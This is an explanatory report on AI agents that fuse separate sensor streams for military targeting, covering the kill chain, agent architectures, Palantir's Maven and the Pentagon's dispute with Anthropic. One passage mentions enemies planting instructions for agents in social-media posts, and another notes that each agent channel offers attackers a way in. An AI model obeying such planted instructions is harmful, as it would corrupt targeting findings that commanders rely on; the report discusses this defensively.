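# AI agents for separate sensor streams in military decision support, and the risks of faster targeting

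## From sensor data to a strike decision: the process and its terms

A military multi-agent decision-support system is software in which several artificial-intelligence programs each analyze one part of the incoming intelligence and contribute their findings to a single picture for a commander. One program may analyze satellite images, another intercepted radio signals, and another drone video. Each continuing flow of data from one kind of source is a sensor stream. Commanders and their staffs use the combined picture for many purposes. Targeting (deciding what to attack, with what, and when) raises the hardest questions.

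A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, and the person decides. Its most consequential output is the target recommendation, a proposal that staff consider a particular object or person for attack. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it, commanders say*, the retired American general Ross Coffman gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. In the same article, David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, described the difference as one between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. In practice, the distinction depends on how much the person does between receiving the recommendation and giving the order.

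### The targeting cycle and the kill chain

The US armed forces have published their targeting doctrine at length, but they restrict distribution of the working-level manual for targets that turn up during operations. That manual is *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), from ALSSA, a centre that writes procedures shared by the US services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the targeting cycle into six phases, which can overlap: (1) the commander sets objectives; (2) staff study the enemy and develop targets that serve those objectives; (3) they match weapons to the targets and estimate the effects; (4) the commander approves a list and assigns forces; (5) units plan and carry out the missions; and (6) staff assess the results.

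The kill chain is part of the fifth phase, execution. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This list grew out of an October 1996 speech by Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff. He predicted that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

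How fast staff must work depends on when they learn of the target. Deliberate targeting is for targets they learn of early enough to plan for. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, preparing one day's orders for air missions usually takes 72 to 96 hours. About five daily orders are in progress at any time. Staff are still assessing the results of the oldest, while the newest is only a set of objectives. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear or change after the day's order has gone out, and staff may have only minutes to deal with these. The Air Force calls it a mistake to equate "deliberate" with fixed targets and "dynamic" with moving ones. A bridge becomes urgent if enemy columns reach it sooner than expected, and planners can schedule an attack on a vehicle if they learn in time where it will be.

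A mobile missile launcher falls between the two. The Joint Chiefs use mobile ballistic missiles as their example of a time-sensitive target, "normally known but not located". Staff can settle much in advance, including the target's priority and the guidance for attacking it, but the strike has to wait until somebody finds the vehicle.

### One launcher, step by step

In an invented example, a force knows that its opponent has truck-mounted ballistic missiles and roughly how many, but not where they are. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in the operation, has already designated the launchers as time-sensitive targets, which only that officer may do. At dawn, a radar satellite detects a long vehicle at the edge of a wood, 400 metres from a village. The vehicle could be a launcher or a timber lorry.

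The find step began before the image was taken, when intelligence staff studied the terrain and the enemy's habits and pointed sensors at likely hiding places. An analyst now judges the detection good enough to evaluate further, which makes the vehicle an "emerging target". Staff can still discard it, put it on the no-strike list, pass it to the planners who handle deliberate targeting, or keep looking.

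To fix the target, they have to establish what the vehicle is and exactly where it is. That takes more sensors, perhaps including a drone diverted from another task. The air component commander, who runs the air campaign, may have to decide whether to divert it, though staff on the operations floor of the air headquarters often can. Analysts then combine the drone video, the radar image and any other reports they hold into one estimate of what the object is, where it is and what it is doing, a process called fusion. The fix step should produce positive identification, coordinates precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the launcher will stay. NATO (2016) has a near-identical sequence with an added step, "exploit". Italy entered a reservation to the alliance's doctrine stating that in dynamic targeting it places positive identification in the fix step. The placement matters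 because the track and target steps both start from an object that has already been identified, so a mistake in identification can carry through later steps before anyone checks it again.

Meanwhile, operators keep a sensor on the vehicle, which is the track step. If they lose the vehicle under the trees, they must fix its location again, and possibly find it again.

Most of the deciding happens in the step confusingly called "target". Operations staff validate the launcher: they check that attacking it serves the commander's objectives, that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the operation's orders on the use of force) permit the attack, and that the site is not on a restricted or no-strike list. Military lawyers (judge advocates in American usage) advise on the legal questions, but according to the Air Force, commanders and operators make the decision. Other specialists choose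 a weapon and estimate the harm it would do to civilians and their property (collateral damage estimation). With a village 400 metres away, the estimate may lead them to choose a smaller bomb or a different angle of approach.

The commander weighs that estimate under the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The Joint Chiefs insist that no numerical process may settle the question alone, and cases that exceed set criteria are referred to the defence secretary or the president. Otherwise, the joint force commander may keep the authority to approve the strike or delegate it to the air component commander, who can delegate it further to the chief of the operations floor.

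In the engage step, the headquarters sends the order to a crew. The crew and controllers keep checking before and during the attack that the object is what they believe it to be. In the assess step, staff use sensors to observe the site again, establish whether the weapon hit, and make a first estimate of the damage. If they confirm a miss, they may authorise another attack.

Legal review, harm estimation and command approval for a planned target take place in separate phases spread over days. For the launcher, all three take place in the target step, which the Air Force says can be the longest of the six, and the crew in the wood may be preparing to drive off in the meantime. Staff can save time without AI by working on several steps in parallel or agreeing on guidance beforehand. Using an armed drone also saves time, because it can strike the target it finds, with what the Joint Chiefs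 call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour in dynamic targeting as in deliberate targeting, but concede that staff may know the target in less detail when they strike. The target file needs only enough detail to support the operational and legal requirements. The Air Force wants commanders who shorten the decision cycle to weigh risks that include friendly fire, harm to non-combatants, two units attacking the same target, and the use of whatever munition is already in the air. The Joint Chiefs describe find, fix, track and assess as the steps that rely most on sensors and intelligence, and target and engage as the steps that involve a lot of labour and decision-making. If software shortens find and fix, a commander can use the time saved for the checks in the target step, or can strike sooner.

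### Kinds of intelligence and the people who read them

Targeting has traditionally relied on imagery from satellites, aircraft and drones, which shows an object's shape and position. But a satellite can see an area only when its orbit allows. According to the U.S. Air Force's intelligence doctrine, demand on individual satellites also often exceeds their capacity, and a skilled enemy can hide from them or deceive them. A decoy made of plywood and sheet metal may look like a real target from above. Aircraft can stay over an area, but they see less far into enemy territory when air defences keep them at a distance.

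Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other emissions, such as radar. It can arrive almost at once if a receiver recognises the transmitter, but much later if someone has to decrypt and translate a conversation. A launcher crew that keeps radio silence produces nothing to intercept. An intercept locates only the transmitter, which may be in a command vehicle several kilometres from the missile.

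Human intelligence comes from sources such as informants, prisoners and patrols. It is often the slowest kind, taking hours or days to reach the people who need it, and the source may be mistaken or lying. But it can reveal things no camera records, such as the unit's orders to move at noon. Open-source intelligence is material that anyone can obtain, such as news reports and social-media posts. A villager's video of the launcher might be online within minutes, but it takes time to check whether it actually shows a different road or last year's exercise. The Air Force's targeting doctrine treats signals, human and open-source reporting as equal in value to imagery, and sometimes more valuable.

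For decades different people handled these sources, often in different buildings. Reading a radar image and translating an intercepted call take different skills, and secrecy kept the work further apart. As a result, American intelligence work is commonly divided by discipline, each with its own managers in the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. A regional military command cannot directly task the centres that supply it with signals intelligence, because they belong to the National Security Agency and requests must go through it. One merit of the separation was that a signals analyst who had never seen the radar image could not be swayed by it.

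The machines were separate too. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen describe sensors whose custom data formats made it hard to exchange data, and analysts who consulted printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled people moving detections through "eight or nine systems". Drew Cukor, founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to bring AI into this work, said that analysts spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing and the rest getting the data together. His figure is a recollection, and he was describing the problem that his own programme set out to solve. But the U.S. Air Force also complains in its doctrine of "stovepiped" targeting systems that cannot exchange data with the standard tool.

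Armed forces bring this scattered information together in a common operating picture, a shared map or display that commanders and staffs work from. The launcher appears on it as a symbol, whichever sensor found it. The symbol shows the analysts' conclusion, but the person looking at the map cannot tell how sure they were or what they relied on unless the designers have included a way to show it.

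### Classifier, chatbot, agent, orchestrator

A shared map does not reduce the volume of material to be analyzed. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Several quite different kinds of program, all called AI, are now offered as a remedy.

A fixed image classifier, trained on labelled pictures, takes an image and returns a label with a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.87". The score can be read as an 87 per cent chance of being right only if someone has tested it against known cases. According to CSIS, vision models in the Pentagon's current software find possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box. Given the picture from the wood, the classifier can label it but cannot request a second picture.

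A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. This training enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. The simplest kind of chatbot is a large language model with a chat window. An analyst could paste in three reports about the launcher and ask whether they are consistent. The chatbot would use those reports and its training to write a fluent but possibly wrong answer, then wait for the next question.

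An agent is a program, here usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. For example, an agent asked whether the vehicle at the wood is a launcher might fetch last week's images of the same spot, run the image classifier on them, note that the place was empty on Tuesday, search the intercept log for nearby transmissions, and write up a finding. No programmer sets this sequence in advance. This makes an agent more useful than a classifier for an open question but harder to test, since two runs on the same question may take different steps. Suppliers use the word "agent" loosely. In its documentation, Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's main targeting software, offers users "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools", which could describe an agent or a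 chatbot with a search function.

An orchestrator is the agent or software layer that splits a request into tasks, assigns them to other agents and combines their answers. Suppose an officer asks whether the vehicle is a launcher and how long it will stay. The orchestrator sends the images to one agent, the intercepts to another and the villagers' reports to a third, then returns a paragraph of text and a symbol on the map. The officer can still open the radar image and the intercept log, two layers below this summary, but may not do so with only ten minutes left. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

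## How the work is divided among agents

The simplest multi-agent system for intelligence gives each sensor stream its own agent, which receives no other data. Each agent sends its findings to an orchestrator, which compares them, asks for more information where they conflict, and updates the common operating picture. In the strict form of this design, the sensor agents do not message one another directly, and the orchestrator reads only their written findings, not the images or recordings.

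Engineers call this a centralised or hub-and-spoke layout. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on tracing faults in agent systems, lists it as one of four common layouts, along with hierarchical systems, decentralised systems, and systems in which agents share a pool of messages. In a hub-and-spoke system, the orchestrator has the whole task, while the agents below it receive only sub-tasks and generally cannot see what these are for. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) concludes that an orchestrator which splits a task badly, or picks the wrong specialist, spoils the work of every agent beneath it. For example, if the orchestrator sent the signals agent the wrong map square, the agent would accurately report that nobody was transmitting there.

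### Other ways of dividing it

A hub-and-spoke layout determines which programs communicate but not what each one is responsible for, so designers can divide the work in different ways.

The work can be divided by task, so that one agent detects objects in every stream, another classifies them and a third drafts recommendations. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from mobile-phone network security, where one agent sorts incoming data, a second classifies threats and a third responds to them.

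The work can also be divided by the sections of a military staff. At a conference in August 2026, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, the chief AI officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, asked his audience to imagine an agent that manages intelligence collection communicating with agents for operations and fires (artillery and air strikes), logistics, communications and planning, according to DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026). An agent for fires would presumably read whatever a fires officer reads, whichever sensor it came from. Kinney said this was two to five years away, and his agency is still building the data connections such a system would need.

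A third option is to use a single model for all the data. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *MultiFM*, a US Air Force research project, aims to build one "autonomous decision assistant" that takes in radar images, optical and infrared images, laser scans, ground-level sensor data and text. Its researchers object to models that handle only one kind of data because engineers have to redevelop them whenever the task or sensor changes. They also say that current general-purpose vision models may be inadequate where users need accurate representations of reality and numerical estimates of uncertainty.

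The oldest option is a fixed fusion pipeline, which uses no language model. Programmers decide in advance which coordinates and labels all sensors must use, when two detections count as the same object, and which events raise an alert. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) supposes that such a system would probably display the reading of the most confident sensor, perhaps with a count of how many others agreed. A commander who decides mid-operation to look for a hostage cannot simply tell the system to start looking. Her example of a system in this role is Lattice, battle-management software from the American arms company Anduril. Anduril advertises that Lattice connects thousands of sensors, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that it runs on language-model agents.

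Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) calls existing fusion engines "static and inflexible" and unable to handle situations outside their rules or training. Scale AI sells the Pentagon the alternative. Testers can also expect a fixed rule to give the same answer when they repeat the same inputs, an advantage the company doesn't mention.

Proposals tend to mix these principles. Scale AI imagines one system for satellite imagery, another for signals intelligence, another for political and economic shifts, and another that runs simulations. The first two are defined by stream, the third by subject, and the fourth by task.

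### The launcher again

Suppose the force with the long vehicle at the edge of the wood uses one agent for each sensor stream. The times and figures below are invented.

At 05:40 the radar satellite takes its image. The imagery agent receives the file with its time, ground coordinates and viewing angle. The agent's language model is bad at finding vehicles among trees, so the agent calls a detector, a classifier that also marks where the object is in the image. Such tools are on the market, and Airbus' *Why we need AI within Defence* lists one called VISIO, which identifies military aircraft and vessels in satellite images. A truck-mounted launcher is neither, so this force would need a detector trained on radar images of both launchers and lorries. The detector returns a box around the vehicle, the label "missile launcher" and a score of 0.71. The agent fetches two earlier images of the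 same spot, finds the spot empty in both, and writes to the orchestrator.

The orchestrator then queries the signals agent for any transmissions near that point within the past hour. This agent works from radio recordings, and it too needs specialised tools to match them with known transmitters. DataRobot's *Mission-ready AI* advertises a similar "Radio Intelligence Agent" that lets users ask questions about raw radio signals in ordinary language. In the example, the signals agent finds no military transmission, which proves little because the crew may be keeping radio silence. It does detect a tracking device of a type that haulage firms fit to lorries.

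| Field | Message from the imagery agent | Message from the signals agent |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Long vehicle, probably a missile launcher, possibly a timber lorry | Commercial vehicle-tracking device |
| Place | Edge of the wood, to within 15 metres | An ellipse of 600 by 200 metres, covering the edge of the wood and part of a road |
| Time | Observed 05:40, sent 05:49 | Observed 05:31, sent 05:52 |
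| Confidence | 0.71 (detector's score) | 0.80 (match with known transmitters) |
| Provenance | Image number, detector and version, two earlier images | Receiver, recording number, signal library and version |

The orchestrator needs all of these fields. It uses the margin of error in the location to assess whether the two reports could concern the same vehicle. It needs both the observation time and the sending time, because a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers nine kilometres in the nine minutes between the image and the message. It uses provenance, the record of the original data and the processing steps behind a finding, to detect when a later report rests on the same satellite image and therefore adds nothing new.

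The two messages appear to conflict, and the confidence figures do not settle the matter. The 0.71 is the confidence in what the vehicle is, and the 0.80 is the confidence in what kind of device sent the signal, so averaging them would be meaningless. Either the vehicle is a lorry, or there is a launcher in the wood and a lorry on the road nearby.

*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes how an orchestrator can work through such a problem. The orchestrator calls a helper agent, treats the answer as a new observation, reasons about the next step, and revises its interim conclusion if the answers are inconsistent. Here the next step is to look again with a different sensor, which Scale AI calls cross-cueing. In Scale AI's example, a ground sensor picks up a tremor and the orchestrator directs a high-resolution camera or a drone to the spot.

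In Scale AI's description, the orchestrator commands the camera or drone directly, whereas in the headquarters described earlier, an officer decides whether to take a drone off another task. The designers of a real system would have to choose whether the orchestrator sends that officer a request or orders the drone to move. Turning a fixed camera disrupts little, but a drone that leaves its post stops watching something else.

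Suppose the officer agrees. At 06:10 the video agent runs its own detector on the drone's pictures and reports four axles, a long canister and no logs, with a score of 0.93. The orchestrator updates its estimate. If jamming had disabled the radio receiver, the orchestrator might have left out the signals agent. *Enwar 3.0* (2026) addresses the same situation in civilian wireless networks by preparing a language model to justify leaving out a degraded sensor, such as a radar. A commander would want that justification too, because "no transmissions" and "no working receiver" look the same on a map.

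The commander receives a symbol marked "probable missile launcher, 06:10", a short paragraph and, in a well-made system, links to the image, the video and the intercept. If the paragraph is full enough, it will mention the tracking device, which may mean that a civilian driver is a few hundred metres away. A shorter version would report only that radar and video both indicate a launcher, because the tracker no longer affects the identification. But the staff who estimate civilian harm need to know about the lorry, and an orchestrator asked only to identify the vehicle is likely to omit it unless its designers have instructed it otherwise.

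### What designers have published

Braga and his colleagues at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica published the most explicit of the military proposals in September 2026. Their system would support all three Brazilian armed forces. Its "orchestration core" takes requests from a commander, analyst or staff officer and delegates the work to specialised agents. Each agent can access only the tools and data its role requires. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect, and the design excludes autonomous offensive action.

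The system would do four kinds of work: decision support, analysis of the situation, feasibility studies (for example, of buying new equipment), and suggesting countermeasures. Braga and colleagues also set four levels of permission:

- For administrative work, agents may freely query and consolidate data that is not sensitive, and their output is limited to reports and analyses.
- For strategic work, they may use consolidated intelligence to produce analyses and scenarios, and generals and the defence ministry decide.
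- For operational work, they may correlate information from a whole theatre of operations and propose courses of action, which the operational commander must approve.
- For tactical work, they may receive live sensor data from a particular platform or unit, but may only issue alerts and suggestions.

The design restricts agents by role instead of assigning one to each sensor stream. The agent that assesses threats is supposed to correlate radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports by itself, then show the operator its chain of evidence. The researchers call their contribution conceptual and leave the prototype to future work, but they name existing software that could be used to build it and propose a way to evaluate the result.

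Davidovic's sketch is shorter and more technical, though she is a philosopher and uses it to criticise such systems on ethical grounds. She imagines a language model as the orchestration layer of a fusion system, with specialised nodes below it that put data into a common form, filter it, or draw inferences from context. The model describes the situation in ordinary language, for example that the force is now tracking trucks in an off-grid area, and passes the description to the nodes.

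Her example is a single vehicle that a radar measures at 45 miles per hour and a visual tracker at 38. A node given the description could recognise that the sensors are viewing the same vehicle from different angles and with different delays, and could merge the readings. A fixed pipeline would need a hand-written rule for each pair of sensor types. This flexibility also creates a risk of merging separate vehicles, which Davidovic does not dwell on in this example. Two trucks on the same road, one at 45 and one at 38, would produce the same pair of readings, and the node could merge them if the description suggested a single truck. With a hand-written rule, an engineer can at least look up the largest speed difference the rule allows. The sketch includes no test of either method.

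When Airbus set out its plans in June 2026, Jonathan Debure, who leads the technical work, said the company had "defined" about 90 specialised agents. They include a data selector, which picks out relevant images, sensor data and text, and a tasking agent, which sends drones or satellites to collect more. The framework is meant to identify which combination of agents a problem requires, and to address invented content and untraceable answers, two familiar weaknesses of language models. Users would type a request in their own words and get a map with the sources linked and highlighted, instead of a plain chat window. Debure eventually wants a "mesh" of agents that runs from soldiers' handheld devices to regional headquarters.

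Airbus does not say how many of the 90 agents work and reports no trial results, so its account is best read as a statement of intent. Judging by the two agents it names, the work appears to be divided by task, since the data selector reads across all the streams. The company's existing Fortion intelligence software is more closely divided by stream, with separate modules for imagery, signals, human and open-source intelligence.

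The nearest match to one agent per stream is the MultiINT Toolkit from World Wide Technology (WWT), an American IT company. WWT's *AI-powered multi-domain intelligence analysis for mission teams* (2026) describes how an analyst types a question and a supervisor agent routes it to a signals-intelligence agent, a geospatial agent and others. The output is a fused picture in which every conclusion can be traced to its original data. An earlier video, WWT's *MultiINT Toolkit Demo* (2025), presents missile defence as one use. The match is inexact because "geospatial" covers several sensors and the supervisor chains the agents together. If the signals agent receives the imagery agent's finding before it starts work, its reading is no longer independent. WWT promises a complete picture in "moments, not hours" but publishes no measurements.

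Danti, a start-up in Atlanta, runs its agents simultaneously, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform*. The company models them on human experts in imagery, sensor data, open-source reporting and organisations' internal systems, so here too the work is divided mostly by source. Intelligence Community News' *Danti launches next-gen Agentic Intelligence Platform* relays the company's account of Trojan Footprint 2026, a special-forces exercise in Europe with some 3,000 participants. Planners there used the software on unclassified commercial images, maritime data, signals and news after analysts had fallen behind with requests. The account omits how often the software's findings were right.

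*Dynamic Intelligence and Orchestration*, from the American non-profit Riverside Research, describes a prototype that ties agents and tools to particular data suppliers. One agent handles satellite images from BlackSky, and separate tools handle ships' identification signals and location data from mobile devices. The prototype divides the work by database, and one database can hold data from many sensors.

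A search of public sources up to October 2026 found no military design that assigns agents strictly by sensor, and no independently reported trial of one, though classified or unpublished work may exist. It is also unclear how the Pentagon divides the work in its Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* does not specify the division, but MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* calls the agents "mission-focused", which suggests they are divided by purpose.

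### Reasons for separate agents, and their costs

The usual technical argument for dividing the work is that agents can specialise. *Orchestra-o1* (2026), civilian research on agents that handle several kinds of media, describes designs in which a text-based language model plans and sub-agents with their own tools handle perception. This makes a system easier to extend. Ustun argues in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that no single agent can manage all the parts of a complex military plan. His laboratory at the University of Southern California builds training scenarios using an orchestrator and helper agents, with the work divided by planning product, such as terrain analysis or unit positions. He reports that a multi-agent system also beat single agents at designing solvable physics puzzles, but his essay gives no figures, and that task is quite different from reading radar images.

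Specialisation is a better argument for separate detectors than for separate agents, because one agent could call a radar detector, a video detector and a signal library in turn. Separate agents also do not fix the language model's weaknesses. Ustun acknowledges that current models still struggle to produce precise coordinates and sometimes confuse directions. In a targeting system, an agent would do better to copy coordinates from the detector's output than to let the language model write them.

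Secrecy is a stronger reason to use separate agents. An agent inside the National Security Agency's network could read the raw intercepts and release only a finding. Scale AI proposes a central coordinator that enforces "least-privilege" access, so each agent can reach only what its job requires. Separation also limits the damage if an enemy hides instructions for an agent in a social-media post, because the agent that reads the post has no access to the intercepts.

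The orchestrator still has to combine the agents' findings. Either it and everyone who can query it need clearance for the most secret material, or the signals agent must remove whatever would reveal how the agency obtained the intercept. Removing those details also removes part of the finding's provenance, so an officer who wants to check the finding may be unable to open the recording.

Limited bandwidth is the most practical reason to divide the work this way. A drone on a weak radio link may be unable to send continuous high-quality video, but it can easily send a message with five fields. Scale AI wants to run small detection agents beside the sensors so that less raw data has to be sent. When several sensors raise an alarm at once, its system would send the most threatening event at higher resolution and summarise or drop the rest. Nobody at headquarters could later examine the dropped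 data, including any events the system had wrongly ranked as unimportant.

Separate parts are also easier to replace. Riverside Research found that once its framework was in place, adding agents became quicker and simpler. Danti's chief executive, Jesse Kallman, similarly says that his product does not depend on whichever model is best in a given quarter. This advantage holds if engineers retest the whole system after each change. The orchestrator receives only a score from each detector, and a 0.71 from a new detector may correspond to a different error rate than a 0.71 from the old one.

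In the strict design, no agent sees all the raw data, a drawback that better components cannot remove. Davidovic gives an example. A commander believes that a hostage is in one of several trucks, and three cameras have each caught a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing. An agent that can read all the feeds could put the three glimpses together. With one agent per camera, each would have to report a patch of blue that meant nothing by itself. The orchestrator could tell them to look for blue if it knew about the clothing beforehand and the footage still existed. It could also fetch the raw footage itself, but that would use up the bandwidth and breach the barriers that separate agents were meant to protect. With one agent per discipline, connected only through the orchestrator, the design could rebuild in software the "stovepipes" that a supplier criticizes in NV5's *Orchestrating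 Intelligence Across Domains for a Unified Multi-Int Enterprise*.

Five agents under one orchestrator need five links, plus ten more if the agents may also consult each other. Engineers at both ends of every link have to agree on clocks, coordinates, labels and what a confidence figure means. Braga and colleagues add that each new channel to another agent gives an attacker another way in. Routing can also vary. Riverside Research reports that it identified an approach in which a router determines the intent behind each request and which action should follow. It also reports further work on making the choice of agents more predictable.

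A single model that reads every stream would avoid most of these links. But it would produce no separate messages, so an officer who doubted a report of a launcher could not compare the imagery finding with the signals finding.

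## What armed forces have announced and put into use

The Pentagon's main targeting software grew out of a project to find objects in drone video. Lawfare traces the idea to Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who later ran the project. In 2011 he helped bring Palantir's data software to US forces in Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users in eight weeks. The software combined records from different sources, which revealed that US troops had raided one location at least 20 times. Some years later, at the Pentagon, Cukor proposed using AI to analyse drone footage. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked for a demonstration, and a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 for training work.

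US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Project Maven in April 2017. Its software was meant to detect, label and track objects and people in images from aircraft and satellites. By December, staff had labelled 150,000 images by hand as training examples. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main supplier.

"Maven" now refers both to this programme, which still produces computer-vision models, and to the Maven Smart System, the map-based platform that displays the models' detections alongside other data. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*. In one of these exercises in early 2023, Maven passed target data through an air operations centre, and a B-52 bomber dropped live munitions on a training target.

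By 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that figure from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and adds that industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. The figure is a count of feeds, and several feeds can carry the same image.

### From detections to strike options

Maven's designers later connected the detections to the choice of weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a vehicle that the software has detected and sees which aircraft or other weapons are available nearby. An algorithm ranks them, and the user can compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result through the sensors.

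One interface now covers every step of the kill chain, from find to assess. It also shows where civilians live. But CSIS lists time, distance and fuel as the criteria for comparing weapons and does not mention expected civilian harm, so staff presumably estimate that separately. For the launcher near the village, the fastest weapon on the list might also carry the largest bomb.

DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* quotes a former senior defence official who thought Maven might move from being a platform for sharing intelligence to one for command and control, through which commanders direct their forces. The demonstrations suggest that it already had the functions for both. The Marine Corps also promotes Maven for "rapid sensor-to-shooter engagements through a fully digital workflow".

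### The language-model layer

Users reach the language models through a separate Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven Threads answers questions about uploaded documents, and Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build small functions that call a language model. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

The models may also take part in the analysis itself. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that they can process thousands of vehicle detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Analysts can check a vehicle label against the picture, but they cannot check an interpretation of intent in the same way, because a picture does not show whether a column of lorries is preparing to attack or withdraw.

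Accounts of how staff use the models differ. Scientific American describes Anthropic's model, Claude, as summarising information for the Pentagon and unable to "pull a trigger". *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that draws on BBC interviews, describes a larger role. According to the BBC's sources, data from Maven went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model that does not fire weapons can still influence what a commander reads.

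Defence officials say the system processes about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). They have not said how often staff check the summaries against the original pages.

### How widely Maven is used

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget, and the services are expected to provide training and maintenance for it. Feinberg also moved the platform's administration from the NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. However, Palantir had said in 2024 that Maven became a programme of record at the NGA in 2023. When DefenseScoop asked how the two transitions differed, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

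Pentagon official James Mazol said at a conference that more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System by 22 September, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to the war with Iran, in which officials credit Maven with helping to strike thousands of targets. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, already used the system. A licence dated 1 October also allows access for all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves.

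Most of these people probably have little to do with choosing targets. The Marines, for instance, now file routine situation reports through a Maven application. The user count shows how widely the Pentagon has distributed the software, but it is weak evidence of how many people nominate or approve targets with it, or of how well it works.

### The dispute over Claude

Claude powered Maven's language-model tools when the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that existing rules already prohibited those uses. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, CBS News published an order of 6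 March 2026 that gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products.

Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that removing Anthropic's models from Maven was difficult because Palantir had built many of the system's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said Maven users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and liked them better than Anthropic's models, and had found xAI's Grok faster than either (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

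Other people familiar with the Pentagon's systems gave the BBC a different account, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Neither side has published records showing when Maven changed models.

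According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a California judge sided with Anthropic in August over wider federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

The change matters when assessing Maven because, as Scientific American points out, each model makes different kinds of mistakes. Analysts who have learned to spot Claude's mistakes may miss those ChatGPT makes.

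### Reports written by machine

Maven's summaries normally go to someone who can open the underlying data. But in September 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, produced with language models. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton was responsible for adding the models.

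In the launcher example, a detector would find the long vehicle, a language model would write the report, and the report would reach headquarters without an analyst editing it. Unless someone at headquarters took over the analyst's job, no one would be there to notice the missing logs or ask about the lorry. Whitworth's statement was a forecast, and he left the post in November 2025. It shows what the agency intended, but not how many such reports commanders have received or how accurate they were.

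### Agents already at work

The best-documented agents inside Maven deal with transport. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data scientists on its operations floor during the war with Iran. They built about 33 tools in the first two weeks, the command's chief data and AI officer told DefenseScoop. The Vanguard USA summarised the interview in *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The data scientists used AI Hivemind, a Palantir product that coordinates agents.

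One tool collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect access to bases or airspace. The command also used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the operation. About half of the 33 tools remain in use. The Vanguard USA found no second report to confirm the numbers. The official said many details of other tools are classified.

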